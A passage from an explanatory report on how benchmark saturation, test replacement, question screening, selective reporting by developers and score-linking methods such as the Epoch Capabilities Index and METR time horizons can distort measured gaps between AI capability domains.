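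Comparing the two models within a subject is safer, because both answered the same questions. GPT-4o gained 13 to 19 points in the three subjects that depend on calculation and reasoning, and almost nothing in law and psychology. The standard deviation across the six subjects fell from 13.3 points to 10.8. Both profiles come from MMLU-Pro, so a change of test did not cause the fall. The size of the fall still depends on the choice of questions, because engineering started so low and gained so much.

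MMLU no longer serves as a test of the strongest models. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes it as too easy for them and noisy in parts. It makes MMLU-Pro harder in turn by adding more plausible wrong options, to see how models respond as questions become less familiar.

### A leaderboard that changed all its tests

The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, compared openly available language models under identical conditions. In 2024 its operators replaced every test at once. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons: models had reached human level on several tests, some had probably trained on test questions, and some tests contained errors. Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the new version with an average of 43.02, followed by Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67.

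The change altered the abilities measured as well as the tests. The old version included HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and TruthfulQA. The new one added a test of following exact instructions and another of reasoning over texts of about 1,000 words. Profiles from the two versions therefore have different axes, and comparing their spreads would mix a change in the systems with a change in the abilities measured.

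Hugging Face also changed the scale, setting random guessing to 0 and the highest possible score to 100. A raw score of 30% becomes 22 on a test with ten options but only 7 on one with four. On raw averages, the two hardest tests were competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro. On the new scale, they were competition mathematics and GPQA, a graduate-level science test on which most models scored close to chance. The rescaling therefore changed which domain looked weakest after mathematics, even though the models' answers were the same. Correcting for guessing is sensible, but it does not make the tests equally difficult.

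Most models kept roughly the same relative positions. Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA were reasonably correlated with the old MMLU scores, as were scores on the new mathematics test with those on the old one, GSM8K. But some models that had scored 0 on GSM8K because of a fault in how the software ended their answers did well on the new test, and others that had scored high on GSM8K fell almost to 0. For these models, changing the test could turn mathematics from their weakest area into a relative strength, or the reverse.

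Changing how a test is scored can act like replacing the test. In February 2025 Hugging Face corrected the software that read answers to the hard mathematics problems and re-scored 3,751 submissions, with the same questions and models. According to tairc, in *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average result rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. If scores on the other tests stayed the same, the average model's mathematics score rose by that much relative to its other scores.

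Hugging Face archived the old results, so anyone can see the break. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, when a post by burtenshaw on the platform called it "completed, retired, dead".

### An index that changes several times a year

Composite indices, which combine results from several tests into one number, now change tests much more often. The best known is probably the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, the ranking company that dropped SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, released in January 2026, compared with 73 on the previous version.

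Artificial Analysis (2026) made further changes in June, when it replaced three tests with newer versions, removed another and changed the weights. On 4 September it dropped GPQA Diamond, which it considered saturated, and added two harder tests. Version 4.3, released three days later, upgraded one test and added another.

The gap between Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 widened from 10 points in August to 15 on version 4.3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell 12 points, from 63 on version 4.1.1 in August to 51 on version 4.3 in September. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fell 17 points, from 53 in August, according to a post by Willison (2026), to 36 on version 4.3. The claim that an open model had passed 50 was therefore no longer true in September, though it had been in August.

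Neither August score was close to 100, so a ceiling on the whole index cannot account for the wider gap, but ceilings on some of its tests might. Suppose a quarter of the index came from saturated tests on which the two models tied, and they were 13.3 points apart on the rest. The overall gap would be 10 points. Replacing the saturated quarter with tests on which the models were 20 points apart would raise it to 15. The gap may instead have widened because the new tests measure kinds of work at which DeepSeek's model is weaker. A middling total can hide saturated tests, so an analyst would need the scores on each test to find them.

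By November 2026 the index had reached version 5.0.1, with nine tests in four categories that count equally. None of the tests discussed in the GLUE and MMLU cases is among them. The category scores look like a ready-made capability profile. Sebastian Raschka, who collects them for many models, gives these figures for Mistral Large 4 on version 5.0:

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 40.6 |
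| General | 31.7 |
| Coding | 18.9 |
| Science | 13.0 |

Knowledge work is 27.6 points ahead of science, but the two categories are scored differently. Most of the knowledge work score comes from AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects scored with Elo ratings, which depend on how often a model's work beats that of other models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 converts to 50 points. Dividing by 3,000 instead would give 33 points and lower the category score by 10, with no change in the model's work. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to change these constants as models improve.

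The floors differ as well. A fifth of the general category's score comes from a test that rewards a model for not giving false answers, so a model that declined every question in that test would still earn about 20 points in the category. Declining every question in the science tests would earn none, because both count only correct solutions. The science category also includes only the 40 hardest of the 70 problems in a physics research test. Mistral Large 4 may well be worse at science than at knowledge work, but the 27.6 points do not establish that.

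Artificial Analysis also tests older models on new versions, so an analyst can avoid splicing by taking every score from the same version. This removes the jump at each replacement but moves the distortion to the early years. The new tests are too hard for the models of that period, so a constant gap in capability seems to widen as scores rise from near zero.

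## Which tests get written, reported and retired

The measured spread can mislead even when every score in a portfolio is correct, because it depends on which tests people chose. Test developers decide which questions to keep and which domains to write for. AI developers decide which results to publish, and analysts decide how to divide the results into domains. Each choice can bias the spread, often in a predictable direction.

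### Questions kept because models fail them

Developers of hard tests often try draft questions on current models and keep the ones the models get wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this for the 2,500 expert-written questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Before anyone could submit a question, software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts went on to human reviewers.

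On the finished test, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as "partially by design". They attribute scores above zero to chance variation in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

MMLU-Pro used a milder filter. It tested eight small, openly available models on the old MMLU questions and dropped any question that more than four of them answered correctly. Questions that only stronger models could answer stayed in, and GPT-4o scored 72.6% on the resulting benchmark.

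Suppose test developers write 1,000 questions that fairly represent a domain, then screen them strictly by keeping only the 400 that one model fails. An equally able rival and next year's model each solve 540 of the 600 discarded questions and some of the 400 kept.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Solved among the 400 kept | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening model | 60% | 0 | 0% |
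| Equally able rival | 60% | 60 | 15% |
| Next year's model | 70% | 160 | 40% |

The screening model scores 0% on the new test, although it can solve most questions in the domain. The rival scores 15 points higher without being any better, because it makes its mistakes on different questions. Next year's model is 10 points better than both on the full set, but on the new test it leads the screening model by 40 points and the rival by 25. Converting the scores to log-odds does not remove the exaggeration, since the gap between the rival and next year's model is 0.44 units on the full set and 1.33 units on the new test.

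Suppose the domain is mathematics, and that the screening model scores 40% on an unscreened visual puzzle test and next year's model scores 50%. On the full sets, mathematics leads visual puzzles by 20 points in both years. With the screened mathematics test, mathematics trails by 40 points in the first year and by 10 in the second. The gap appears to shrink by three-quarters, although both domains improved by 10 points on the full sets.

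If developers screen the questions in every domain against existing models, all scores start near zero and the spread between domains can only grow. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam partly fit this pattern. On its text-only questions, o1 scored 7.4% in mathematics and 8.8% in the humanities. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in the screening, scored 18.6% and 5.2%. But DeepSeek-R1 was not used either, and its scores of 9.1% and 10.4% were about as close as o1's. The models' own strengths must therefore explain some of the difference in spread.

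An unscreened rival may also have a smaller advantage than in the invented example. Grok 2, from xAI, scored 3.0%, almost the same as GPT-4o. A question that several models miss is more likely to be hard for every model than one that a single model misses.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected results from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Its figures imply that the 56 models with a result on Humanity's Last Exam averaged about 38%. This average gives stronger models more weight and includes some results obtained with tools. The rise is probably too large to be explained only by newer models making different mistakes from older ones, but it is steep partly because questions that models could already answer were removed when the test was built.

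### Domains where hard tests are easier to write

Automatic screening works only if a computer can check the answer. Phan and colleagues therefore banned open-ended questions and subjective interpretation, and required short, verifiable answers. Even so, they estimate that experts dispute the answers to 15.4% of the public questions, and to about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Answers to mathematics problems and programming tasks are usually easier to settle. Questions such as how to calm a quarrel between colleagues, or which of two business plans is wiser, have no agreed answer for a computer to check.

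Cost may widen the difference. Esposito and Zhang build their economic model on this relation:

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity

Validity measures how well a benchmark's items separate the leading systems. It falls when models outgrow the items or when developers train on them, so the scores become noisier. To restore it, someone has to write new items that match the leading systems' ability. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder items cost increasingly more to write because fewer people can write them, so every advance in AI makes the next replacement more expensive. A private developer receives only part of a test's value to society, so it spends less on new items than would be best for society.

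Their model does not distinguish domains, but a simple extension does. Suppose a question of difficulty 0 costs $100 in both mathematics and planning, and each extra unit of difficulty doubles the cost in mathematics and triples it in planning. A budget of $100,000 buys 1,000 questions of difficulty 0 in either domain. At difficulty 4, it buys 62 in mathematics and 12 in planning, so a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 6 points in mathematics and 14 in planning. The developers might reasonably publish the new mathematics test and keep the old planning one.

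Esposito and Zhang support their claim about the rising cost of test items with pay data from micro1, which recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. Pay that rises with difficulty is consistent with the model, but it does not show that the cost of test items rises at an increasing rate. Esposito and Zhang also do not compare costs between domains. They describe hard items as ones that depend on tacit judgment and often have contested answers, so planning and social judgment are plausibly expensive to test, but they do not measure this.

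The bias depends on what happens to domains that are hard to test. If nobody writes tests for them, they are missing from the profile. Systems are probably weak in these domains, since Toner argues that training works best on tasks with clear answers, so the measured spread is probably too small at every date. If these domains keep their old tests while mathematics gets harder ones, its true lead can appear to shrink or reverse.

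Developers can sometimes find a substitute that a computer can score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from experience by having them play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Epoch has so far found little evidence that they do. Adding such a test to a portfolio would immediately widen the measured spread, even though the weakness already existed.

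Scores for open-ended work, such as Elo ratings, may have no maximum. Zhu and colleagues convert these to a 100-point scale by setting the best observed result to 80. The leading model therefore cannot score above 80 on such a test, however good its work becomes, though it could approach 100 in mathematics.

### What developers publish

Much of the evidence about capability profiles comes from the documents that companies publish with new models. *GardenBench* (2026) describes the concern that providers can publish the tests their models do well on and withhold weaker results. If a model scores 90%, 85%, 60% and 40% in four domains, the standard deviation is 20.1 points, but leaving out the 40% reduces it to 13.1. If the previous model's report had included all four domains, a reader would see convergence that came entirely from the omission.

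Even a complete set of scores may not describe one model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company's Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If one variant scored 80% in mathematics and 40% in writing, and another scored 40% and 80%, reporting the better score in each subject would show 80% in both, an even profile that neither variant had.

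Companies can also influence which tests exist. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and that the partners kept the funding secret until OpenAI released o3 and used the test to advertise the model's capabilities. The funding helped to supply a hard test in a domain where OpenAI wanted to show progress, though it does not show that the scores were wrong. Esposito and Zhang include such influence in their model. They argue that a benchmark producer can shape the overall result without altering any weights, by choosing which capabilities to include and when to retire unfavourable items.

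Selective reporting can distort the spread between domain scores more than the average score. Suppose a company published only its best mathematics tests, which raised its mathematics score by 8 points, and chose tests fairly in three other domains. Its average across the four domains would rise by only 2 points, but the lead of mathematics over the others would grow by 8.

The evidence on whether developers drop saturated tests is mixed.

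- **Reports up to March 2026.** *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists benchmarks from its sample that appeared in the releases of 11 commercial models from April 2025 onwards. MMLU appears for seven, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, long after leading models had bunched together on it.
- **Later models.** *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no MMLU or MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.
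- **The wider sample.** Zhu and colleagues find that tests widely considered saturated appear less often in recent reports. Yet 61 of their 117 models reported AIME 2025, more than reported Humanity's Last Exam, although the average score was already about 89%.

The comparison by Zhu and colleagues is also partly circular, because they chose the "active" tests for still being included in recent reports, so that group was bound to look more current. Among the 60 tests that Akhtar and colleagues studied, how often developers reported a test had almost no correlation with how saturated it was (0.05).

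Developers therefore seem to retire saturated tests slowly and inconsistently. A missing score does not prove that a test is saturated. According to the study of Indian models, a company may also omit a test because of cost or marketing strategy. In the same study, Indian models do best on MMLU and MATH-500, which leading companies have begun to omit. An analyst who built each model's profile from its own report would therefore be comparing results on different tests.

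When a company drops a saturated test without replacing it, its profile may lose the highest score. Scores of 95%, 60% and 40% in three domains have a range of 55 points, but without the 95% the range is 20. Retiring a saturated test can therefore make a profile look more even, just as omitting a weak result can.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the influence of any one company by keeping only benchmarks that appear in at least two of five release reports. This rule excludes tests that one developer chose to flatter its own model. It also excludes any domain that all five developers avoid because their models are weak in it.

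### How many tests count as one domain

The same results can produce different spreads depending on how an analyst divides them into domains. Suppose a system scores 90% on every mathematics test and 40% on tests in three other domains. Its profile has four scores if mathematics counts as one domain, but six if algebra, geometry and probability count separately.

| Mathematics scores at 90% | Other scores at 40% | Range | Standard deviation |
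|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 21.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 25.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 50 | 21.7 |
| 27 | 3 | 50 | 15.0 |

For a profile with two levels, the standard deviation is the gap between them multiplied by √[p × (1 − p)], where p is the share of scores at the higher level. This is largest when half the scores are high, so splitting a strong domain raises the standard deviation when fewer than half are high and lowers it when more than half are. Hard tests seem easier to write in mathematics and coding, so a growing portfolio could come to have mostly high scores and appear to converge.

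The range, by contrast, can never fall when a domain is split, because an average always lies between the highest and lowest of its parts. If the mathematics score of 90% is an average of 98% in algebra and 82% in geometry, splitting mathematics raises the range from 50 points to 58.

Analysts can count benchmarks in very different ways. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for documenting test results, covered 635 single benchmarks in June 2026 and grouped them into 62 families and 10 composites. A profile based on the same results could therefore have hundreds of scores or only ten. Researchers also count repeated tests differently: the benchmark audit merges all years of the AIME contest into one family, while Zhu and colleagues list AIME 2025 as a separate test.

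An analyst can stop the number of tests from affecting the spread by averaging the tests within each domain first and using the same domains at every date. The choice of domains still affects the result, but keeping them fixed prevents a change of domains from creating a trend.

### The case for following the frontier

Many researchers want benchmark portfolios to change. If the five best systems all score 99% on a mathematics test, another year of 99% scores provides almost no information about them. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and clear rules for revising or retiring tests. Zhu and colleagues rank 158 tests by how well they separate models, how much room they leave for improvement and how widely they are reported for capable models. Humanity's Last Exam ranks first and MMLU 126th. A ranking like this is sensible for choosing between today's models.

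New tests can also cover areas that earlier ones missed. Epoch AI added nine benchmarks to its tracking in one month, covering areas such as cybersecurity, forecasting and research-level physics, and 13 more by early July 2026. Keeping the old set unchanged would have preserved continuity but left those areas out.

Choosing tests with room for improvement distorts claims about trends, because it tends to keep leading scores in the same middle band whatever happens to the underlying abilities. Suppose the leading system's ability is 5 in mathematics and 3 in visual puzzles, and developers choose tests whose difficulty matches its ability in each area. It scores 50% on both. If its abilities rise to 9 and 4 and developers choose new tests to match, it still scores 50% on both. The gap between its abilities has grown from 2 units to 5, but the measured gap is still zero.

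Real replacements are less regular, and the series break more often for strong domains than for weak ones. Seven of Epoch's 13 latest additions also count toward its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of ability. New tests may skew such a scale as well as extend it.

Developers could make old and new results easier to compare by continuing to run old tests for a while after introducing new ones. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping saturated tests as basic checks, which would preserve some overlap if companies still published the results. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live questions secret but disclosing how producers write, test and retire them. Analysts could then date each change to a portfolio and check whether it coincides with a sudden change in the spread.

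| Choice | Direction of bias | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep questions that current models fail, in one strong domain | The domain looks too weak at launch and then improves too fast, which can create false convergence | Models used for screening score near zero, and others do better |
| Developers screen questions in every domain | The spread is too small at launch and then widens | All domains start near zero |
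| Developers write hard tests mainly where answers are easy to check | The spread is too small while other domains are missing, and jumps when someone adds them | The profile has no tests of planning or social judgment |
| Developers replace tests only in strong domains | Strong domains look too weak, so their lead shrinks or reverses | Test ages differ widely between domains |
| Companies omit weak results, or retire saturated tests without replacing them | The spread is too small, and appears to fall if omissions increase | A new model's report lacks tests that its predecessor's report included |
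| Analysts split a strong domain into several tests | The standard deviation rises at first and falls once strong scores are the majority, while the range stays the same or grows | The number of scores per domain changes between dates |
| Developers match every test to the leading systems | The spread stays small whatever the abilities do | Leading scores return to the middle of the scale after each replacement |

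## Putting successive tests on one scale

An analyst cannot compare a score of 95% on an old mathematics test with a score of 82% on a harder new one without knowing how much harder the new test is. Linking estimates that difference from the scores of systems that took both tests, and uses it to place both tests, and every system that took either of them, on one scale.

### How linking works

The Epoch Capabilities Index links dozens of benchmarks. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who give each system one number, its ability, and each benchmark two, its difficulty and its slope:

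expected score = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

"Logistic" refers to the S-shaped curve from the earlier examples. The analyst starts with only the scores. A computer sets every ability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues fitted the curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to connect the tests.

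Scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, the common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Epoch AI now rescales the index, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

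Linking tests lets scores in a strong domain rise past the old test's ceiling. For example, three systems from successive years take mathematics tests, but system C never takes the old one.

| System | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | 1.1% |
| B | 95.3% | 18.2% |
| C | not taken | 81.8% |

1. Set the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The log-odds of the old scores then give A an ability of 1 and B an ability of 3.
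2. The log-odds of A and B on the new test are −4.5 and −1.5. These differ by 3 units while the abilities differ by 2, so the new test's slope is 1.5.
3. B's log-odds of −1.5, divided by the slope, place it 1 unit below the new test's difficulty, which must be 4.
4. C's log-odds of 1.5 place it 1 unit above that difficulty, so its ability is 5.

Ability grew by 2 units from A to B and by 2 more from B to C. On the old test, C would have scored 99.3%, so the ceiling would have hidden most of the second gain.

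The result depends heavily on A's score of 1.1%, which is about one right answer on a 100-item test. If A had scored 2%, the slope would be about 1.2, the difficulty 4.3, C's ability 5.5 and the gain from B to C 2.5 units. If only B had taken both tests, the analyst would have had to assume a slope.

Ho and colleagues report a similar weakness in their real data. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and the researchers think the fit probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. Domains where AI systems are strong tend to get new tests first. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of a domain's newest test, it will also overestimate the ability of systems that do well on that test.

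*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, links successive tests by first fitting ten "anchor" benchmarks on their own. Each anchor must connect older models with newer ones and still separate recent models, which rules out saturated tests. Even so, the typical gap between a predicted and an actual score is 0.449 units of log-odds, or about 11 percentage points for a model predicted to score 50%.

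### Why one index cannot show unevenness

Linking mathematics tests to one another extends the scale for mathematics. The Epoch index also puts tests of programming, science and vision on the same scale by treating scores on all of them as dependent on one ability, which Epoch AI calls an over-simplified assumption. If two tests are equally difficult and equally steep, a system that scores 90% on one and 40% on the other gets the same index value as a system that scores 65% on both.

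A weakness that all systems share disappears in a less obvious way. The table shows abilities in mathematics and two possible histories of ability in visual puzzles. As in earlier examples, both tests have a true difficulty of 0 and a true slope of 1.

| Year | Mathematics | Puzzles, constant gap | Puzzles, closing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

If the gap is constant, one ability value per system (1, 3 and 5) fits every score perfectly when the puzzle test has a difficulty of 2. The systems' weakness at puzzles is then recorded as difficulty of the test. If the gap closes, the same values again fit perfectly when the puzzle test has a difficulty of 1.67 and a slope of 1.5. Real convergence would therefore appear in the index as a steeper test. An analyst who has only these AI systems' scores cannot tell whether the systems converged or the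 test is steeper, because both explanations predict exactly the same results.

Differences between systems remain visible. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Ho and colleagues' fit predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

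Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but these do not form a capability profile either. As Epoch AI explains, a model with a mathematics index of 160 has the mathematics scores expected of a model with a general index of 160. If its general index is 155, it is better at mathematics than other models of its general level. Because the method scales every domain's index to the general one, the indices don't show whether AI systems as a group are further ahead in mathematics than in programming, or whether that lead is shrinking.

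### How much one ability explains

A single index would be a poor summary if systems that did well on one test often did badly on another. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests rank the systems in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI says 15 elsewhere), with at least five systems in common for each pair, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

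Tests can be highly correlated whether the spread grows, shrinks or stays the same. In both histories in the last table, the mathematics and puzzle tests rank the three systems identically, so the correlation is 1 whether the gap stays constant or closes. It would also be 1 if the gap doubled, as long as both abilities kept rising.

Differences in release date can also inflate the correlations. Suppose developers release two systems a year for three years, and each system beats all those from earlier years on both tests. Within each year, one system is better at mathematics and the other at puzzles. The rank correlation across all six is 0.83, although the two tests rank every pair from the same year in opposite orders. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

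Krakauer measured how much of the agreement comes from release dates. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. He then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the original scores and 77% after he removed the time trend. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and every pair remained positively correlated. Release dates therefore explain some but not most of the agreement, at least in this small sample.

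Krakauer also compared models released close together, and found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers stopped following one recipe of larger models and more data. A ceiling could produce the same fall. When a test saturates, the remaining differences between scores are mostly due to chance, so they agree less with the results of other tests. MMLU, one of his five benchmarks, had already plateaued by early 2024. Ceilings can make domains look more equal in average score while making them look less related in how they rank systems. After September 2024 he has only four models, too few to test whether a second component has emerged.

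Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to a large collection of benchmark scores in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component captured about half the variation, with positive weights on all the benchmarks that mattered most. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave high scores to models that were good at agentic tasks such as operating a computer, and low scores to models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name. Burnham estimated the many missing results from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

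Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. In a deep world, however, weak domains would improve somewhat without dedicated work, whereas in a contingent one the unevenness depends on where developers focus their effort. Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

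### Keeping several dimensions

The ADeLe Team, which develops a different kind of scale, objects to extracting abilities from scores. If nearly all models of a generation have a capability, or nearly all lack it, that capability explains no differences between them and the analysis will not find it. The number of abilities researchers find therefore depends on which models and tests they include. The team cites one study that found three abilities, another that found one, and Burnham's, which found two.

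One remedy is to give each system several abilities from the start:

log-odds of success = weight 1 × ability 1 + weight 2 × ability 2 − difficulty

The weights represent how much a test draws on each ability. If both weights are 0.5, a system with abilities of 4 and 0 scores the same as one with 2 and 2, so the analyst also needs tests that depend mostly on one ability to tell them apart. When data are sparse, several sets of axes may fit the same scores equally well. Choosing between them requires extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as able as average adults in every skill.

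Adding people as test-takers reveals weaknesses that AI systems share. In the constant-gap example, the fit gave the mathematics test a difficulty of 0 and the puzzle test a difficulty of 2. If average adults score 50% in mathematics, their ability is 0, and they should score about 12% on the puzzles. If they actually score 95%, the fit needs a second ability, because one cannot describe both people and AI systems. An analyst could also use the distance between average adults and experts as the unit for each ability, although that requires good human results on every generation of tests. The unit would be 0 if experts were no better than average adults at a task.

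ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) measures a model without comparing it with other systems. Experts defined 18 capabilities in advance, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences, and wrote a rubric for each that rates how much of it a task demands. Researchers build a model's profile by plotting how often it succeeds at each level of demand. Adding a new model leaves the demand levels unchanged, but it can shift every value in the Epoch index because Epoch AI refits the index to all the data. The profiles of 15 models also predict results on new tasks. On benchmarks that the team had held back, when a task the model solved is paired with one it failed, the solved task had the higher predicted chance of success in about 73% to 85% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

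The demand ratings also raise a problem for linking, which assumes that the old and new tests measure the same ability. For 14 benchmarks, the team compared the capabilities that developers claimed to test with those the items demanded. Of the six capabilities on MMLU-Pro's two lists, one appeared on both. For nine benchmarks, the lists had none in common. Two tests labeled "reasoning" may therefore be unsuitable for linking.

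ADeLe could show how unevenness has changed over time, since its 15 models range from early OpenAI systems to o1. But comparing capabilities would require level 4 in attention to be as demanding as level 4 in mathematical reasoning, which depends on how the experts wrote the two rubrics. ADeLe also lacks the most recent models. The team says AI has advanced considerably since the first version was released in March 2025, and has asked other researchers to help develop the next one.

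### Time as a common unit

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, measures tasks by how long they take human professionals, a unit that comes from outside the tests. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. METR calculates this with the same logistic curve, using the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this to nine existing benchmarks and, with a different method, to Tesla's self-driving software.

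| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

The results offer little support for convergence. If the horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, and both double three times, they reach 800 and 16 minutes. The ratio stays at 50, while the difference grows from 98 minutes to 784. When domains grow at different rates, even the ratio widens. The horizon for one set of mathematics contest problems doubled about every three months, or 16-fold in a year, while self-driving improved about 1.5-fold. That ratio would grow more than tenfold in a year.

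The evidence for each domain is weak, however. Where METR had only an overall score, it assumed a slope, which exaggerated the growth of the horizon on a programming benchmark whose real slope was much steeper. Only one benchmark, OSWorld, covers operating a computer from images of the screen, and many of the human times are estimates. METR says it does not know whether domains with short horizons will catch up or stagnate. The results date from mid-2025, before the rapid gains in computer use that Kirgis reports.

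Ceilings also affect time horizons. On GPQA Diamond, the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so METR could not measure their horizons reliably. On its own tasks, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and attributed the wide interval to the start of saturation.

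Expressing results in human time makes it easier to replace a test. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks but did not retest the oldest models on it. It joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new ones for later models, and the doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days. Because both sets of tasks use human time, METR could join the estimates without the artificial shift that distorts spliced scores. The join still assumes that the people who timed the two sets were about equally skilled.

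### The objection that capability has no natural scale

Gregory Lewis challenges all these scales in his essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, published on 4 August 2026. He accepts that they usually put systems in the right order but denies that they show how far apart the systems are, information that any claim about a shrinking gap needs.

His argument starts with the assumed curve, which decides how much progress a rise in score represents. Linking requires the same shape of curve for every test in the collection, whether the test covers chess puzzles or science questions. In the example of systems A, B and C, the logistic curve made the gain from B to C equal to the gain from A to B. If scores on the new test rose along a straight line instead, the gain from B to C would be 3.7 times as large, because C scored 63.5 points above B while B scored only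 17.1 above A. Real scores give little reason to prefer either shape.

Lewis also suspects that newer tests, with their steeper slopes, distort the scale. A fit can separate steeper tests from faster progress only under the assumption that all tests share one curve.

New tests may also change the mix of abilities that the scale measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024 along with many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Suppose a system gains 1 unit a year in knowledge and 3 in reasoning, and an index averages its results on four tests. The index rises by 1.5 units a year if three of the tests measure knowledge and one measures reasoning, and by 2.5 if one measures knowledge and three measure reasoning. Switching from the first mix to the second makes progress seem to accelerate, although the system improves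 steadily in each ability.

A change in the mix of tests can also create false convergence. If the system is 4 units stronger in reasoning than in knowledge, its reasoning is 3 units above the general index under the old mix and 1 unit above it under the new mix. An analyst who measured unevenness as distance from the index would see the reasoning lead fall by two-thirds, although the gap between reasoning and knowledge had not changed.

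Other measurements give mixed evidence on whether the acceleration is real. In Epoch AI's study of four metrics, progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models on the general index, on METR's time horizons and on a mathematics index built from individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. It did not speed up on an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. Lewis notes that WeirdML is also a single test with a gentle slope, so it could not show a distortion that comes from adding steeper tests. Both explanations fit the result, but Epoch AI warns that its WeirdML data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

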